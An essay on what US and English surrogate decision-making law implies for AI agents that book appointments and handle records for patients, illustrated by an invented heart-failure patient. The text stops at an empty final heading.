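# What authority should an AI agent have when it acts for a patient? Lessons from the law of surrogate decision-making

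## Who decides for patients, and what AI agents now do for them

The law of surrogate decision-making determines who may accept or refuse medical care for patients who cannot do so themselves. In the United States, most of the rules are in state statutes, which cover who may serve as a surrogate, which decisions that person may make, when the power starts and ends, and who can overrule the surrogate. Legislators wrote these statutes with relatives, friends and court appointees in mind.

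Patients have begun to hand some similar tasks to AI agents, which are software that can take actions for someone, such as booking a visit or sending records, as well as answer questions. Booking a cardiology visit is a much smaller matter than a son consenting to his mother's surgery, but in both cases someone or something other than the patient acts on the patient's health in the patient's name. Lawmakers have spent decades on what goes wrong when people do this. It is unclear how much of their work applies to AI agents and, where it does apply, who would be responsible for an agent's actions.

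### The basic terms

Consent is a patient's agreement to a particular treatment, and clinicians ordinarily need it before they begin. Under the emergency exception, clinicians may presume consent when care cannot wait, the patient is incapacitated and no authorized surrogate is immediately available (Pope, 2025, *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making*).

Capacity is the ability to understand and communicate a particular decision. Clinicians judge it separately for each decision, so the same patient may be able to refuse a blood test but unable to weigh up heart surgery.

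A surrogate is anyone with legal power to make health decisions for a patient who lacks capacity. The three kinds of surrogate differ in where their power comes from.

An appointed proxy is a surrogate the patient named in a signed document, usually a power of attorney for health care. Statutes often call this person a health-care agent, but that term is best avoided when also discussing AI agents.

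A default surrogate is a relative or friend whom the law allows to decide for a patient who appointed no one. According to Pope, the usual order is spouse or domestic partner, adult child, parent, sibling, and then possibly other relatives or a close friend, though states differ.

A guardian is a surrogate whom a court appoints. The court's order fixes how far the guardian's power over health care reaches.

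An advance directive is a document that a person with capacity writes in case they later lose that capacity. It can name a proxy, give instructions about care, or both.

Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate decides as the patient would have decided. A daughter who would want every possible treatment for herself must still refuse a ventilator for her father if he would have refused it. This requires her to know what he would have wanted, and surrogates are often wrong about that.

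The best interests standard means choosing what is best for the patient when the patient's wishes cannot be known. It usually applies when the patient never spoke about the matter and nobody can make a fair guess at what they would want.

In practice, the two standards are combined. Pope describes all three kinds of surrogate as having the same duty to follow the patient's expressed wishes and to act in the patient's best interests in light of any known values and goals. Even a surrogate with full authority should involve the patient in the decision as much as possible.

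### Two statutes

The main legal text used here is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), or Uniform Act. The commission is a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft model statutes in fields where it helps for state laws to match. A model statute has no force until a legislature enacts it. The Uniform Act replaces a 1993 version and includes official comments in which the drafters explain their choices. They wanted to account for electronic documents, unmarried couples who live together, and separate directives for mental health care. They also wanted to clarify when a proxy's power begins, and to address what happens when a patient objects to a surrogate making decisions, an issue that state statutes typically don't cover.

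Two of its definitions matter for nearly everything that follows.

To have capacity, a patient must be willing and able to communicate a decision and must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. To appoint a proxy, the patient need only recognize the person and understand their relationship in general terms. The drafters give the example of someone who knows that they want their adult child to make their health decisions and that an appointment would bring this about, but who cannot follow the risks and benefits of particular treatments. That patient could appoint a proxy but could not write a valid treatment instruction. The law presumes that patients have capacity, and a diagnosis alone does not overcome that presumption.

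The drafters also count a patient as able to communicate if the patient can do so with help, including "technological assistance." Software therefore already has a modest place in the scheme. A patient who can express a choice only through a device is still the one making it.

The Uniform Act also defines a health-care decision, and does so very broadly. The definition covers surgery, medication and artificial nutrition, as well as "selection or discharge of a health-care professional or health-care institution". Choosing a doctor is therefore a health-care decision under the Act, so booking can involve one even when a technology company describes it as mere logistics.

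At least three states have enacted the Uniform Act. Delaware's governor signed it on September 30, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024). Plural Policy's entry on a companion bill, *SB 93* (2025), gives the effective date as September 30, 2025. Utah became the second state in February 2025, as Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reported. Oklahoma followed in May 2026, but its law does not take effect until July 1, 2027, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Ceremonial Signing Recognizes New Protections for Healthcare Decision-Making* (2026).

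The Uniform Act has moved slowly elsewhere. Colorado's commissioners took it off their legislative agenda in December 2025. According to the Colorado Commission on Uniform State Laws' *Bill Summary for Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2025), the state bar association asked for changes to the section on default surrogates, arguing that Colorado already had a working proxy system, and the national commission worried that the changes would undermine uniformity. Virginia legislators carried their bill over to 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *VA HB548 2027*.

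The enacting states' laws also differ. Oklahoma forbids withholding food and liquids necessary to sustain life unless the patient specifically directed it in an advance directive, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). All the versions let clinicians refuse a request for treatment, but Delaware and Utah set a fixed period for transferring the patient elsewhere, while an Oklahoma clinician must keep treating until the transfer happens. So the Uniform Act is best read as a careful recent statement of what American lawyers think the rules should be, and not as the law in most of the country.

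For comparison, England and Wales use the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. As in the United States, the law presumes capacity, and an unwise choice does not by itself show that someone lacks it.

The English statute differs from the American pattern in two ways. First, everyone who decides for a person without capacity must decide according to that person's best interests. Substituted judgment is not a separate standard, although the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Second, England has no default surrogate, so a wife cannot consent for her unconscious husband simply because she is his wife, as she often can in America. A patient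 can appoint a proxy through a lasting power of attorney, which has no effect until the Office of the Public Guardian registers it, and the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy, who roughly corresponds to a guardian. Without either of these, clinicians consult the family and then make the decision themselves.

### What AI agents do for patients in late 2026

A patient-side AI agent is one that the patient chose and that acts for them. A provider-side AI agent is one that a clinic, hospital or insurer runs, directly or through a contractor, to deal with patients. Each has a deployer, the company or institution that runs the agent and sets its terms.

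Patient-side AI agents have come furthest in booking appointments, and much of the recent news concerns one American company, Zocdoc, which lists doctors and sells them bookings. In September 2026 it extended its booking service to Google's Gemini, Amazon Health AI, Yelp and several search engines (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable*). On October 28 Zocdoc (2026) announced that it was opening its infrastructure to AI agents generally. Meta's assistant, Muse, joined in early December. *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Muse can book confirmed appointments with more than 200,000 verified providers and, for eligible users, check an insurance deductible, the sum a patient pays before the insurer starts to pay.

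Zocdoc's chief executive, Oliver Kharraz (2026), explains in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* why AI agents need such a go-between. An agent can recommend a dermatologist, he writes, but it cannot verify that the dermatologist takes the patient's insurance and is free on Thursday at 10:15, or reliably put the visit on the office calendar. Zocdoc has spent nearly twenty years building the connections needed to do both.

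Since opening to AI agents in October, Zocdoc has required them to register and to obtain the patient's consent before booking or cancelling appointments (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). This is permission for a transaction, which is much more limited than consent to treatment. The rule is also a private company's condition of access, which Zocdoc can change. It does, however, settle which agents may use the service and what the patient must agree to first, two matters that any law of AI agents would have to address.

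Kharraz reports that traffic from AI agents doubled about every ten days from early September, and Hughes gives Zocdoc's figure of a nearly thirtyfold rise since July. The figures are consistent, since five doublings over about fifty days is a 32-fold rise. But both measure growth in traffic, which includes searches that never lead to a visit, and the total may still be small if it started very low. Both also come from a company that wants more AI agents to connect. They are decent evidence that patients, or at least their software, have started to arrive, but a poor guide to how many people now get their care this way.

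Hospitals have been more wary. Kharraz called the opening a "contrarian move", and Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, said in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) that health systems must choose between blocking patients' AI agents and building their own. Building their own would often replace an agent that acts for the patient with one that acts for the provider, which is a different service for the patient.

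Doctors pay Zocdoc a fee for new patients who book, including those who come through AI agents, and Kharraz adds that eligible AI partners can earn revenue. Zocdoc tells doctors that its standard booking fees apply when patients find them through Gemini. The term "patient-side" therefore describes who chose the AI agent and whom it is supposed to act for, but does not rule out payment by others.

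The second group of tasks involves medical records. The app directory on Medicare.gov, the US government's site for its insurance program for older people, lists *Zocdoc* as an app that lets patients retrieve clinical records and prior visits, keep them, and share them with new providers. Zocdoc gets the data through TEFCA, a federally backed framework for exchanging records between health networks, using a company called Flexpa. General-purpose assistants can link to a user's medical records too. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a health section of ChatGPT that does this, and Anthropic announced a similar link for Claude. An assistant counts as an AI agent in the sense used here when it acts, for example by forwarding a lab result to a new cardiologist, rather than only reading and explaining the result.

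In treatment choices, AI more often informs than decides. Patients usually ask an assistant about symptoms and options, then settle the matter with a clinician. In a survey that Zocdoc commissioned from Censuswide, 23 percent of patients said they would prefer to consult both a doctor and an AI system. Patients and providers agreed that AI serves patients best before a visit, by helping them prepare, and afterwards, by helping them understand what they were told. That finding is plausible, though Zocdoc sells doctors' appointments and so has an interest in it. The line between informing and deciding is not very firm. An assistant that shows a patient two of five treatment options, or three of thirty cardiologists, has shaped the choice without making it.

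Provider-side AI agents work mostly on the telephone. Since May 2025, Zocdoc has sold medical practices an assistant named Zo, which the company says handles unlimited inbound scheduling calls around the clock (Zocdoc, 2025). *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports a larger step. On November 17, 2026, Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, expanded Amazon Connect Health, its product for clinics and hospitals. A caller can now book an appointment, request a refill and ask about parking in one conversation, including outside office hours. Amazon says its health-system customers report that such routine matters make up as much as 60 percent of patient calls. According to the company, the AI agents give no clinical advice and transfer a call to staff if the matter is urgent or the caller is frustrated or asks for a person.

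The early results come from Amazon and its customers. At UC San Diego Health, the system cut about one minute from calls that had averaged four, which Kayser says saves roughly 630 staff hours a week. That works out to nearly 38,000 calls a week. Callers were also 30 percent less likely to hang up before getting through. But the time was saved on verifying callers' identities, which is also what AI agents at Temple Health in Philadelphia have done on thousands of calls a week since June. Temple says it is about to add prescription management. The results so far are good for identity checks, but there is little evidence yet of how well the agents carry out callers' requests.

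One company can serve both hospitals and patients. Amazon sells Connect Health to hospitals, offers consumers its Health AI assistant, and has owned One Medical, a chain of primary-care clinics, since 2023. Patients can't tell from a brand name or a friendly voice whom an AI agent serves, so they have to know who chose it and on whose behalf it acts.

### Ruth's case

An invented patient, Ruth, illustrates the rules. She is 74 and has heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly for her body's needs. She lives alone, in a state where the Uniform Act is in force. Two years ago she signed a power of attorney for health care that names her son, Daniel, as her appointed proxy. On the same form she wrote that she wants to stay in her home as long as she can, but left the lines about particular treatments blank.

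Last spring Ruth also signed up for a patient-side AI agent from a consumer technology company (the deployer). She gave it access to her patient portal, the website where her clinic posts test results and takes messages. The agent reads her results and visit notes, books and cancels appointments, requests refills and sends records to other doctors when she asks. When it calls the clinic, a provider-side AI agent usually answers.

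If Ruth lived in Leeds, Daniel could not consent for her just because he is her son, and a signed form would not help him until the Office of the Public Guardian had registered it. Where she does live, his paperwork is valid, but Ruth has capacity, so for now she makes her own decisions and Daniel makes none for her. The AI agent already acts for her several times a week, though she authorized it with a few taps and did not finish reading its page of terms.

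## Whether an AI agent can be a proxy in law

If Ruth crossed out Daniel's name on her form and wrote in the name of her AI agent, she would not have appointed a proxy under the Uniform Act. The Act's term for an appointed proxy is "agent", which the Uniform Law Commission defines as an individual whom the patient appoints under a power of attorney for health care. An individual is "an adult or emancipated minor", which excludes software.

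The company behind the software could not be an appointed proxy or default surrogate either, because the Act does not use its broader term "person", which includes businesses, nonprofits and other legal entities, for those roles. It does use the term for guardians, so a court could appoint an organization if the state's guardianship law permits, and the organization could do much of its work with AI. The organization would still be the guardian, and the court could hold it accountable.

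The drafters' comment on the word "individual" is about age, because they wanted to leave children's medical decisions to other state law. So although the text clearly excludes AI agents, it is weak evidence that anyone considered AI proxies and rejected them.

In England, section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the holder of a lasting power of attorney over health and welfare to be an individual aged 18 or over. Parliament did consider companies, but it allowed trust corporations to hold powers only over property and affairs. A bank's trust company, which is authorized to manage other people's property, could therefore look after a patient's savings but could not refuse an operation for her.

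An AI agent can still convey a patient's wishes. Under the Uniform Act, a health-care instruction is any direction in which the patient indicates goals, preferences or wishes about care. The instruction can be spoken, and a record of it can be electronic. If Ruth tells her AI agent that she would refuse a ventilator and it stores her words, those words may well count as an instruction that Daniel has to follow. The AI agent's guess about what she would want does not count, because she never gave that direction.

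### Whose act it is when an AI agent books a visit

Outside health care, the usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the judge-made rules on people who act for others. It is not law, but courts often follow it. Under the *Restatement*, agency requires a principal, who agrees to have someone act on their behalf and under their control, and an agent, who consents to do so. According to comment e to section 1.04, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

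*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) describes this as the apparent consensus but finds it less settled than it looks. The Restatement's words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology changes, and it cites only one article in support, omitting earlier scholars who disagreed. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for example, treat agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Anthony Bellia, by contrast, argues that if a bot held actual authority, the relationship would be unrecognizable as one of principal and agent.

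Statutes on electronic transactions largely avoid the dispute. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to one without human review. The name is misleading, because the drafters' comments treat the program as a tool and attribute its actions to the person using it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. So when Ruth's AI agent asks for Thursday at 10:15 and the clinic's AI agent accepts, the booking is between Ruth and the clinic.

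That rule works well for bookings, but the statute covers only transactions in business, commercial or governmental affairs, and consent to surgery doesn't fit that description well. Consent also depends on the patient understanding the risks, and a program ticking a box on a consent form is not evidence that Ruth understood them.

The statute also gives Ruth less protection from her own AI agent than from the clinic's. If she presses the wrong key while dealing with the clinic's automated line, and the line gives her no chance to correct the mistake, she can undo the result by acting promptly. If her own AI agent picks the wrong clinic, that provision does not apply, and she must rely on the ordinary law of mistake or the clinic's cancellation policy.

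This settles Ruth's position toward the clinic but leaves open her position toward the deployer. She uses the AI agent, but the deployer built it, runs it and can change it overnight. The deployer is a company, so it can be Ruth's agent at common law if it has agreed to act for her under her control. The software would then be only the means by which it acts. Whether the deployer has agreed depends on what it promised and how it behaves, and its terms may well deny that it has.

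The answer is simpler for AI agents that act for a provider. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its website chatbot told a passenger about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to pay. A clinic should likewise expect to be held liable if its AI agent gives a caller the wrong instructions, though a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind American courts.

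### The new personhood laws

Some states have gone further and declared that AI is not a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, programs, hardware and machines of every kind from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code, according to a summary by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

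Other attempts stalled. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but by June the state had enacted almost no AI rules and the sponsor hoped to revive his ideas in later sessions, as High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported. Missouri's bill died when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr, a site that follows state AI law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows that bill still in committee.

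Bans on AI personhood change little for proxies. Utah has enacted both such a ban and the Uniform Act, but even without the ban, the Act's word "individual" would prevent Ruth from naming an AI agent on her form there. The bans matter more where a statute's wording is less clear. A Tennessee court, for instance, could not interpret "person" in a state statute to include an AI system.

The bills' sponsors were mostly worried about blame. Ohio's bill aims to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense (Ohio Capital Journal, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The aim is sensible, but the drafting could hurt patients. Missouri's failed bill would have made "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm from an AI system, and developers responsible for defects and negligence (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1746* summary). Ohio's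 bill would also hold users liable (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Ruth is a user who directs an AI agent. If it cancelled a visit she needed, companies might be able to blame her under a rule meant to stop them from blaming their software.

The Regulatory Review essay objects that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review, although researchers remain unsure whether AI systems might one day have inner experience. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. The objection matters less for proxies, because corporations have no inner experience and the law has treated them as persons for centuries, while a conscious ten-year-old cannot be anyone's proxy. A legislature that wanted AI proxies could create the role by statute and specify who is responsible for them, without taking a view on consciousness.

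### The proposal to let patients appoint a chatbot

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, considers that possibility. It introduces "roboagents", chatbots that a patient authorizes to make medical decisions if the patient loses capacity. A roboagent could be a personal AI companion or a chatbot not trained on the patient's values and preferences. The essay raises worries about autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance.

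An AI companion that has talked with Ruth every day for six years might help show what she would have chosen. An untrained chatbot could work only from her documents and what her doctors and family told it, so appointing one would be more like naming a doctor she had never met.

The companion and the untrained chatbot would also be biased in different ways. A companion might give too much weight to what Ruth said during one bad winter. The untrained chatbot's biases would come from its developer and affect every patient who had appointed it. If a popular chatbot gave up on treatment too quickly, it could shorten thousands of lives before anyone noticed the pattern, while the same fault in Daniel would harm one patient.

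A less familiar worry is that a doctor who acts on a chatbot's instruction may feel that they are making the decision alone. When a doctor withdraws a ventilator at a son's request, the two share the decision and can talk about it before and after.

The best argument for recognizing an AI agent as a legal proxy is that some patients have nobody to appoint. About a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack capacity when a key decision arises, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Those without a relative or friend may depend on a court-appointed stranger or on the clinicians treating them.

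A small experiment in Singapore shows how patients might respond to an alternative. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train a prototype AI proxy built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants considered five stages of an imagined illness, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. At each stage they chose whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the prototype's choice. The prototype simulated training by adding their earlier answers to its later prompts, without changing the underlying model.

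Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. All 15 already knew about lasting powers of attorney, so lack of awareness does not explain this. The researchers recruited participants through social media among people with experience of serious illness, so their answers do not provide an estimate for the general population.

Participants and the prototype agreed 86.7 percent of the time, which is encouraging, but these participants could still state their preferences and correct the system. Some wanted a tool to help them think, while others wanted a proxy with considerable autonomy. Sim and colleagues favor a role between the two, a personal advocate that learns the patient's values over time and speaks for the patient in care-planning conversations. Because such an advocate would not need the power to decide, it would not need most of the legal change that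 roboagents require.

Another argument for recognition rests on the patient's own choice and is harder to answer than the first. The law sets few requirements for a proxy. Ruth could name an unreliable nephew, and nobody would test his judgment. She would only have to recognize him and understand, in general terms, their relationship. If respect for her choice justifies that, it is not obvious why the law should overrule her when she picks software she has relied on for years.

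The same test provides part of the answer. To understand her relationship with a companion, Ruth would have to grasp that it is a commercial service whose owner can alter it, raise its price or shut it down. Many patients would understand this, but some would believe they were appointing a friend. By the time the software made the decision, it might also differ greatly from the software Ruth chose.

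The main objection is that there would be no one to hold responsible. A court can question Daniel, remove him and in some cases order him to pay damages. None of this works on a program, which has no money to lose, and Kolt doubts that financial penalties or social sanctions could work against AI agents. A legislature could make the deployer pay damages instead. That would answer much of the objection but bring a company into a role that both the Uniform Act and English law reserve for human beings.

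Opponents also argue that software does not understand what is at stake. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that one challenge in end-of-life decisions is understanding them emotionally as well as cognitively. She notes that people who say they would never want to live a certain way do not always choose accordingly. A proxy who has watched someone adapt to a wheelchair may know how much weight to give such a remark. But grief and guilt can mislead human proxies, so this objection is weaker than the one about responsibility.

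Whether relatives would trust an AI proxy is harder to predict. CBHD's *A New Online Tool for Creating an Advance Directive* argues that relatives who dislike an AI's recommendation are more likely to defer to a person the patient authorized. This is plausible, but the argument compares an authorized human with an unauthorized AI. Relatives might also defer to an AI if the patient had signed a form naming it.

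Ruth has Daniel to decide for her, so there is little reason to let software make the final decision. The argument for letting it decide is stronger when a patient's only alternative is a stranger. But the stranger could read what the patient had told the AI agent and remain accountable for the decision, which would provide most of the benefit without creating a new kind of proxy.

### How well surrogate law fits a patient who can supervise

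Lawmakers could keep AI agents from being proxies and still borrow the rules for proxies. The argument for doing so relies on several premises:

- The AI agent acts for the patient in matters of health.
- The patient cannot supervise what happens, so the law has to supply safeguards.
- Whoever acts can owe duties and answer for breaking them.

An AI agent that books Ruth's visits and requests her refills satisfies the first premise. The premise about duties is true of the company that deploys the agent but not of the software itself, so any borrowed duty would have to fall on the company.

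The analogy is weakest in its premise about supervision. Surrogate law governs power over someone who cannot check how it is used, but Ruth can read the confirmation, cancel the visit and close her account. She therefore looks more like a client with a lawyer, the kind of relationship agency law was designed for.

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, but does not examine whether it legally applies to them. The problems he identifies also arise in Ruth's case. Her AI agent has read every visit note and she has not. It has to work out whether "sort out my heart appointments" allows it to change cardiologists. It may pass part of a task to another company's AI agent. She also has to trust that it is working for her, a question of loyalty that needs separate, fuller treatment.

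Agency law allows for imperfect supervision. According to the Restatement, a principal's control will be incomplete in practice, and most clients could not spot a mistake in a contract their lawyer drafted. But the principal needs to be able to find out what happened, understand enough to object, and step in while it still makes a difference.

By that standard, Ruth's supervision is real for some tasks and nominal for others. If her AI agent books an appointment for the wrong Thursday, she will see the mistake and can change it. If it requests a refill of a pill her cardiologist meant to stop, she may see the notice without realizing that it is a mistake. If it sends her full record to the wrong office, she may understand what happened but be unable to get the record back. If it draws up a shortlist of cardiologists, she does not see whom it left out, so she cannot object.

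More notices may not help. Kolt warns that monitoring may fail when AI agents act at great speed and scale or in surprising ways, and a patient who gets forty alerts a week will probably stop reading them. It would be better to assess each task separately, much as clinicians judge capacity for each decision. A confirmation afterwards is probably enough for a booking that is easily reversed. Before changing a medication or releasing a psychiatric record, the AI agent should have to explain the step and wait for Ruth's approval. If she still cannot realistically check the work, the reasons behind surrogate law apply to her even though she has capacity.

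Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, identifies another difficulty with agency law. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. A human agent would be liable instead, but if the agent is software, there could be nobody to hold liable in just the cases where it has strayed furthest from its instructions. The law could avoid this by treating the deployer as the agent, but courts would have to disregard terms of service that deny an agency relationship.

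### Product liability and consumer law as alternatives

Product liability avoids that problem because it does not require an agency relationship. The injured patient has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. If Ruth's AI agent dropped the word "urgent" from messages to clinics and she ended up in hospital, she would have a natural claim against the companies that made and supplied it.

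American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But product liability mainly compensates for injury and property damage, so it offers little to a patient whose AI agent steered her to a worse doctor without causing a provable injury. It can also be hard to call one bad choice a defect when the system usually chooses well.

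Consumer law can apply before anyone is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. According to Ungovr, Missouri has no AI-specific law, so its general consumer statute is the main protection there. Tennessee has a narrower rule, in force since July 2026, that forbids developers and deployers from advertising that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick.

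Such rules could stop a deployer from promising Ruth an AI agent that "works only for you" while selling her bookings to the highest bidder. But if the deployer made no such promise, the rules would not ordinarily require it to put her interests first. A proxy owes that loyalty without having promised it, which is the strongest reason to consider surrogate law even while Ruth has capacity.

Product liability and consumer law have one advantage over ordinary agency law because they do not depend on Ruth's supervision. If an infection leaves her delirious tonight, she will stop supervising the AI agent while it still has her password, but the deployer's obligations under both bodies of law will be the same tomorrow.

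## When a proxy's authority begins and lapses

If Ruth becomes delirious, the law has a careful procedure for giving Daniel power to decide for her and for ending that power when she recovers. It has no comparable procedure for the AI agent that was already acting for her.

### How a proxy's power starts

The Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Act presumes that Ruth has capacity. Daniel's power to make treatment decisions under her signed form begins only when a qualified professional or a court finds that she lacks capacity. Lawyers call a power that takes effect only after such an event "springing." Daniel can get access to her records earlier if the form allows it.

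A physician or psychologist may make the finding. States can add physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers with suitable training. Any other clinician responsible for Ruth's care may make it only if she urgently needs a treatment decision and none of these professionals is reasonably available. Neither Daniel nor Ruth's other relatives may make the finding, which prevents the person who would gain the power from deciding when it starts.

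The clinician must examine Ruth in her present condition, by video if state law permits, and cannot rely on last month's assessment or a colleague's alone. The clinician must also reach a reasonable degree of certainty and sign a record of the cause, nature, extent and probable duration of the incapacity. The Uniform Act requires only one finding, but some states require two.

A finding can cover some decisions and not others. The drafters mention a patient who can set goals for treatment but cannot choose among therapies to meet them. Daniel might therefore choose between two heart drugs while Ruth still decides that staying at home matters more to her than living longer.

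Ruth must learn of the finding as soon as reasonably feasible, and so must Daniel. She can object by telling a clinician responsible for her care, by sending a written message to the hospital, or by any other act that makes her objection clear. She does not have to prove that she has the capacity to object. Daniel's power then stops, and clinicians must treat her as having capacity unless one of these things happens:

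- She withdraws the objection.
- A court finds that she lacks capacity.
- She needs a prompt treatment decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm.
- A second qualified professional, independent of the first, confirms the finding.

Even a second finding is not enough to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment that Ruth is asking for. The drafters required a court proceeding for that. A patient who refuses treatment has less protection. If Ruth refused a ventilator and two physicians found that she lacked capacity, Daniel could consent to it, provided that this matched what he knew of her wishes. The difference is defensible because doctors can usually stop a treatment they should not have started, whereas wrongly withholding life-sustaining treatment can cause an irreversible death.

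Ruth, her clinicians, the hospital or someone with a recognized interest in her welfare can also ask a court to decide whether she has capacity. The judge may find incapacity only on clear and convincing evidence. The Uniform Act suggests a hearing within seven days and a ruling within seven more. Although that is quick for a court, a patient in intensive care may need a decision sooner.

Capacity can return. In the drafters' example, a clinician finds that a patient lacks capacity because an acute infection has made her delirious, and the finding becomes ineffective once the infection subsides. One section restores the presumption of capacity as soon as the condition has gone, while another ends the proxy's power when someone finds that the patient has capacity again. A recovered patient might therefore have the presumption back for a day or so before her proxy's power formally ends. It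 would be safer for Daniel to stop deciding as soon as Ruth is lucid.

California has a similar default rule. Under Public.Law's *CA Prob Code Section 4682*, a proxy's authority starts when the patient is determined to lack capacity and ends when she is determined to have recovered it, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. A Californian could therefore give her son authority from the day she signs. The Uniform Act does not offer that option for treatment decisions, although a patient with capacity can always tell her doctor to do whatever her son thinks best.

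England requires less paperwork. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a proxy with power over welfare may act when the patient lacks capacity, or when the proxy reasonably believes this, even if the impairment is temporary. The proxy must consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and when. For a delirious patient, that will often mean postponing any decision that can wait a week.

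### Why ordinary authority lapses and durable powers survive

A proxy's power starts when the patient loses capacity. In ordinary agency, the principal's loss of capacity traditionally ends the agent's authority, because the agent acts under the principal's control and an incapacitated principal cannot exercise control. CLIC's *Agency*, a Hong Kong legal guide, explains that under the old English rule in *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the principal's incapacity automatically revoked the agent's authority.

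American versions give more protection to agents and the people who deal with them. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), a principal's incapacity to contract ends the agency for everyone who has notice of the termination. Section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) goes further, because the principal's loss of capacity ends actual authority only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it.

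Under the *Restatement*, the medical finding that starts Daniel's power may leave an ordinary agent's authority in place, because a few days of delirium are not permanent and the finding comes from a physician rather than a court. But section 3.04 requires the principal to have capacity when the agent acts, and section 3.09 ends authority once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. An agent who knew that Ruth was in the hospital could not safely keep acting as before.

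Ordinary agency lapsed when the principal lost capacity, yet people often want help most once they can no longer supervise it. Legislatures responded with the durable power of attorney, which survives the principal's incapacity. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute on property and finance from the Uniform Law Commission (then known as NCCUSL), makes a power durable unless the document expressly provides otherwise. The drafters assumed that most people would prefer this to a court-appointed guardian.

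These financial powers also take effect at once unless the principal chooses a springing power. The drafters reasoned that anyone trustworthy enough to act after a principal's incapacity is trustworthy enough to hold the power before it. In a survey that NCCUSL cites, 61 percent of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, and 23 percent said their clients preferred springing ones. The drafters suggest that clients who prefer springing powers want to keep their privacy in the hope of never needing help.

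### The gap this leaves for AI agents

Ruth's arrangement with her AI agent does not fit any of these categories well. It is not a power of attorney for health care, because the Uniform Act requires a human proxy and a witnessed signature, and Ruth tapped through a sign-up page by herself.

A financial power of attorney is a closer fit than it first appears. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* allows a company to be an agent, accepts an electronic signature, and covers a record that grants authority even if the words "power of attorney" never appear. A deployer could argue that Ruth's taps created a power of attorney, which would be durable by default. That argument is weak if the deployer's terms state that it is not her agent. Even if the argument succeeded, the statute excludes health-care decisions, so the power might cover paying a pharmacy bill but not choosing a cardiologist.

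That leaves ordinary agency, with the deployer as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, supports this reading. Ruth's loss of capacity could then end the deployer's authority, but under the *Restatement* only once the deployer has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled she lacks capacity. If a court instead treats the software as Ruth's tool, there is no agent whose authority can lapse, and the software keeps running.

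Either way, an AI agent that Ruth set up while she had capacity may keep acting after she can no longer supervise it, without a durable grant of authority. A human agent would probably notice that Ruth had stopped making sense, but software working through a queue may never receive any sign of it.

The rules on notice also give deployers an incentive to stay ignorant, because they generally protect an agent who did not know of the principal's incapacity. Suppose Ruth's AI agent downloads a hospital note containing the word "delirium" and no employee ever reads it. The deployer might say that it did not know of her incapacity. Courts should be slow to accept this, because the company sold Ruth a service that reads her notes. Otherwise, a deployer could protect itself by designing its software to ignore the information that should make it stop.

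Sim and colleagues had participants train a prototype AI proxy. They list accountability and oversight for deploying and cutting off such systems among the main risks that designers still have to address. Ruth's AI agent has far less power than that prototype was meant to simulate, but it needs a cutoff rule sooner because people already use agents like hers.

### Ruth's delirium

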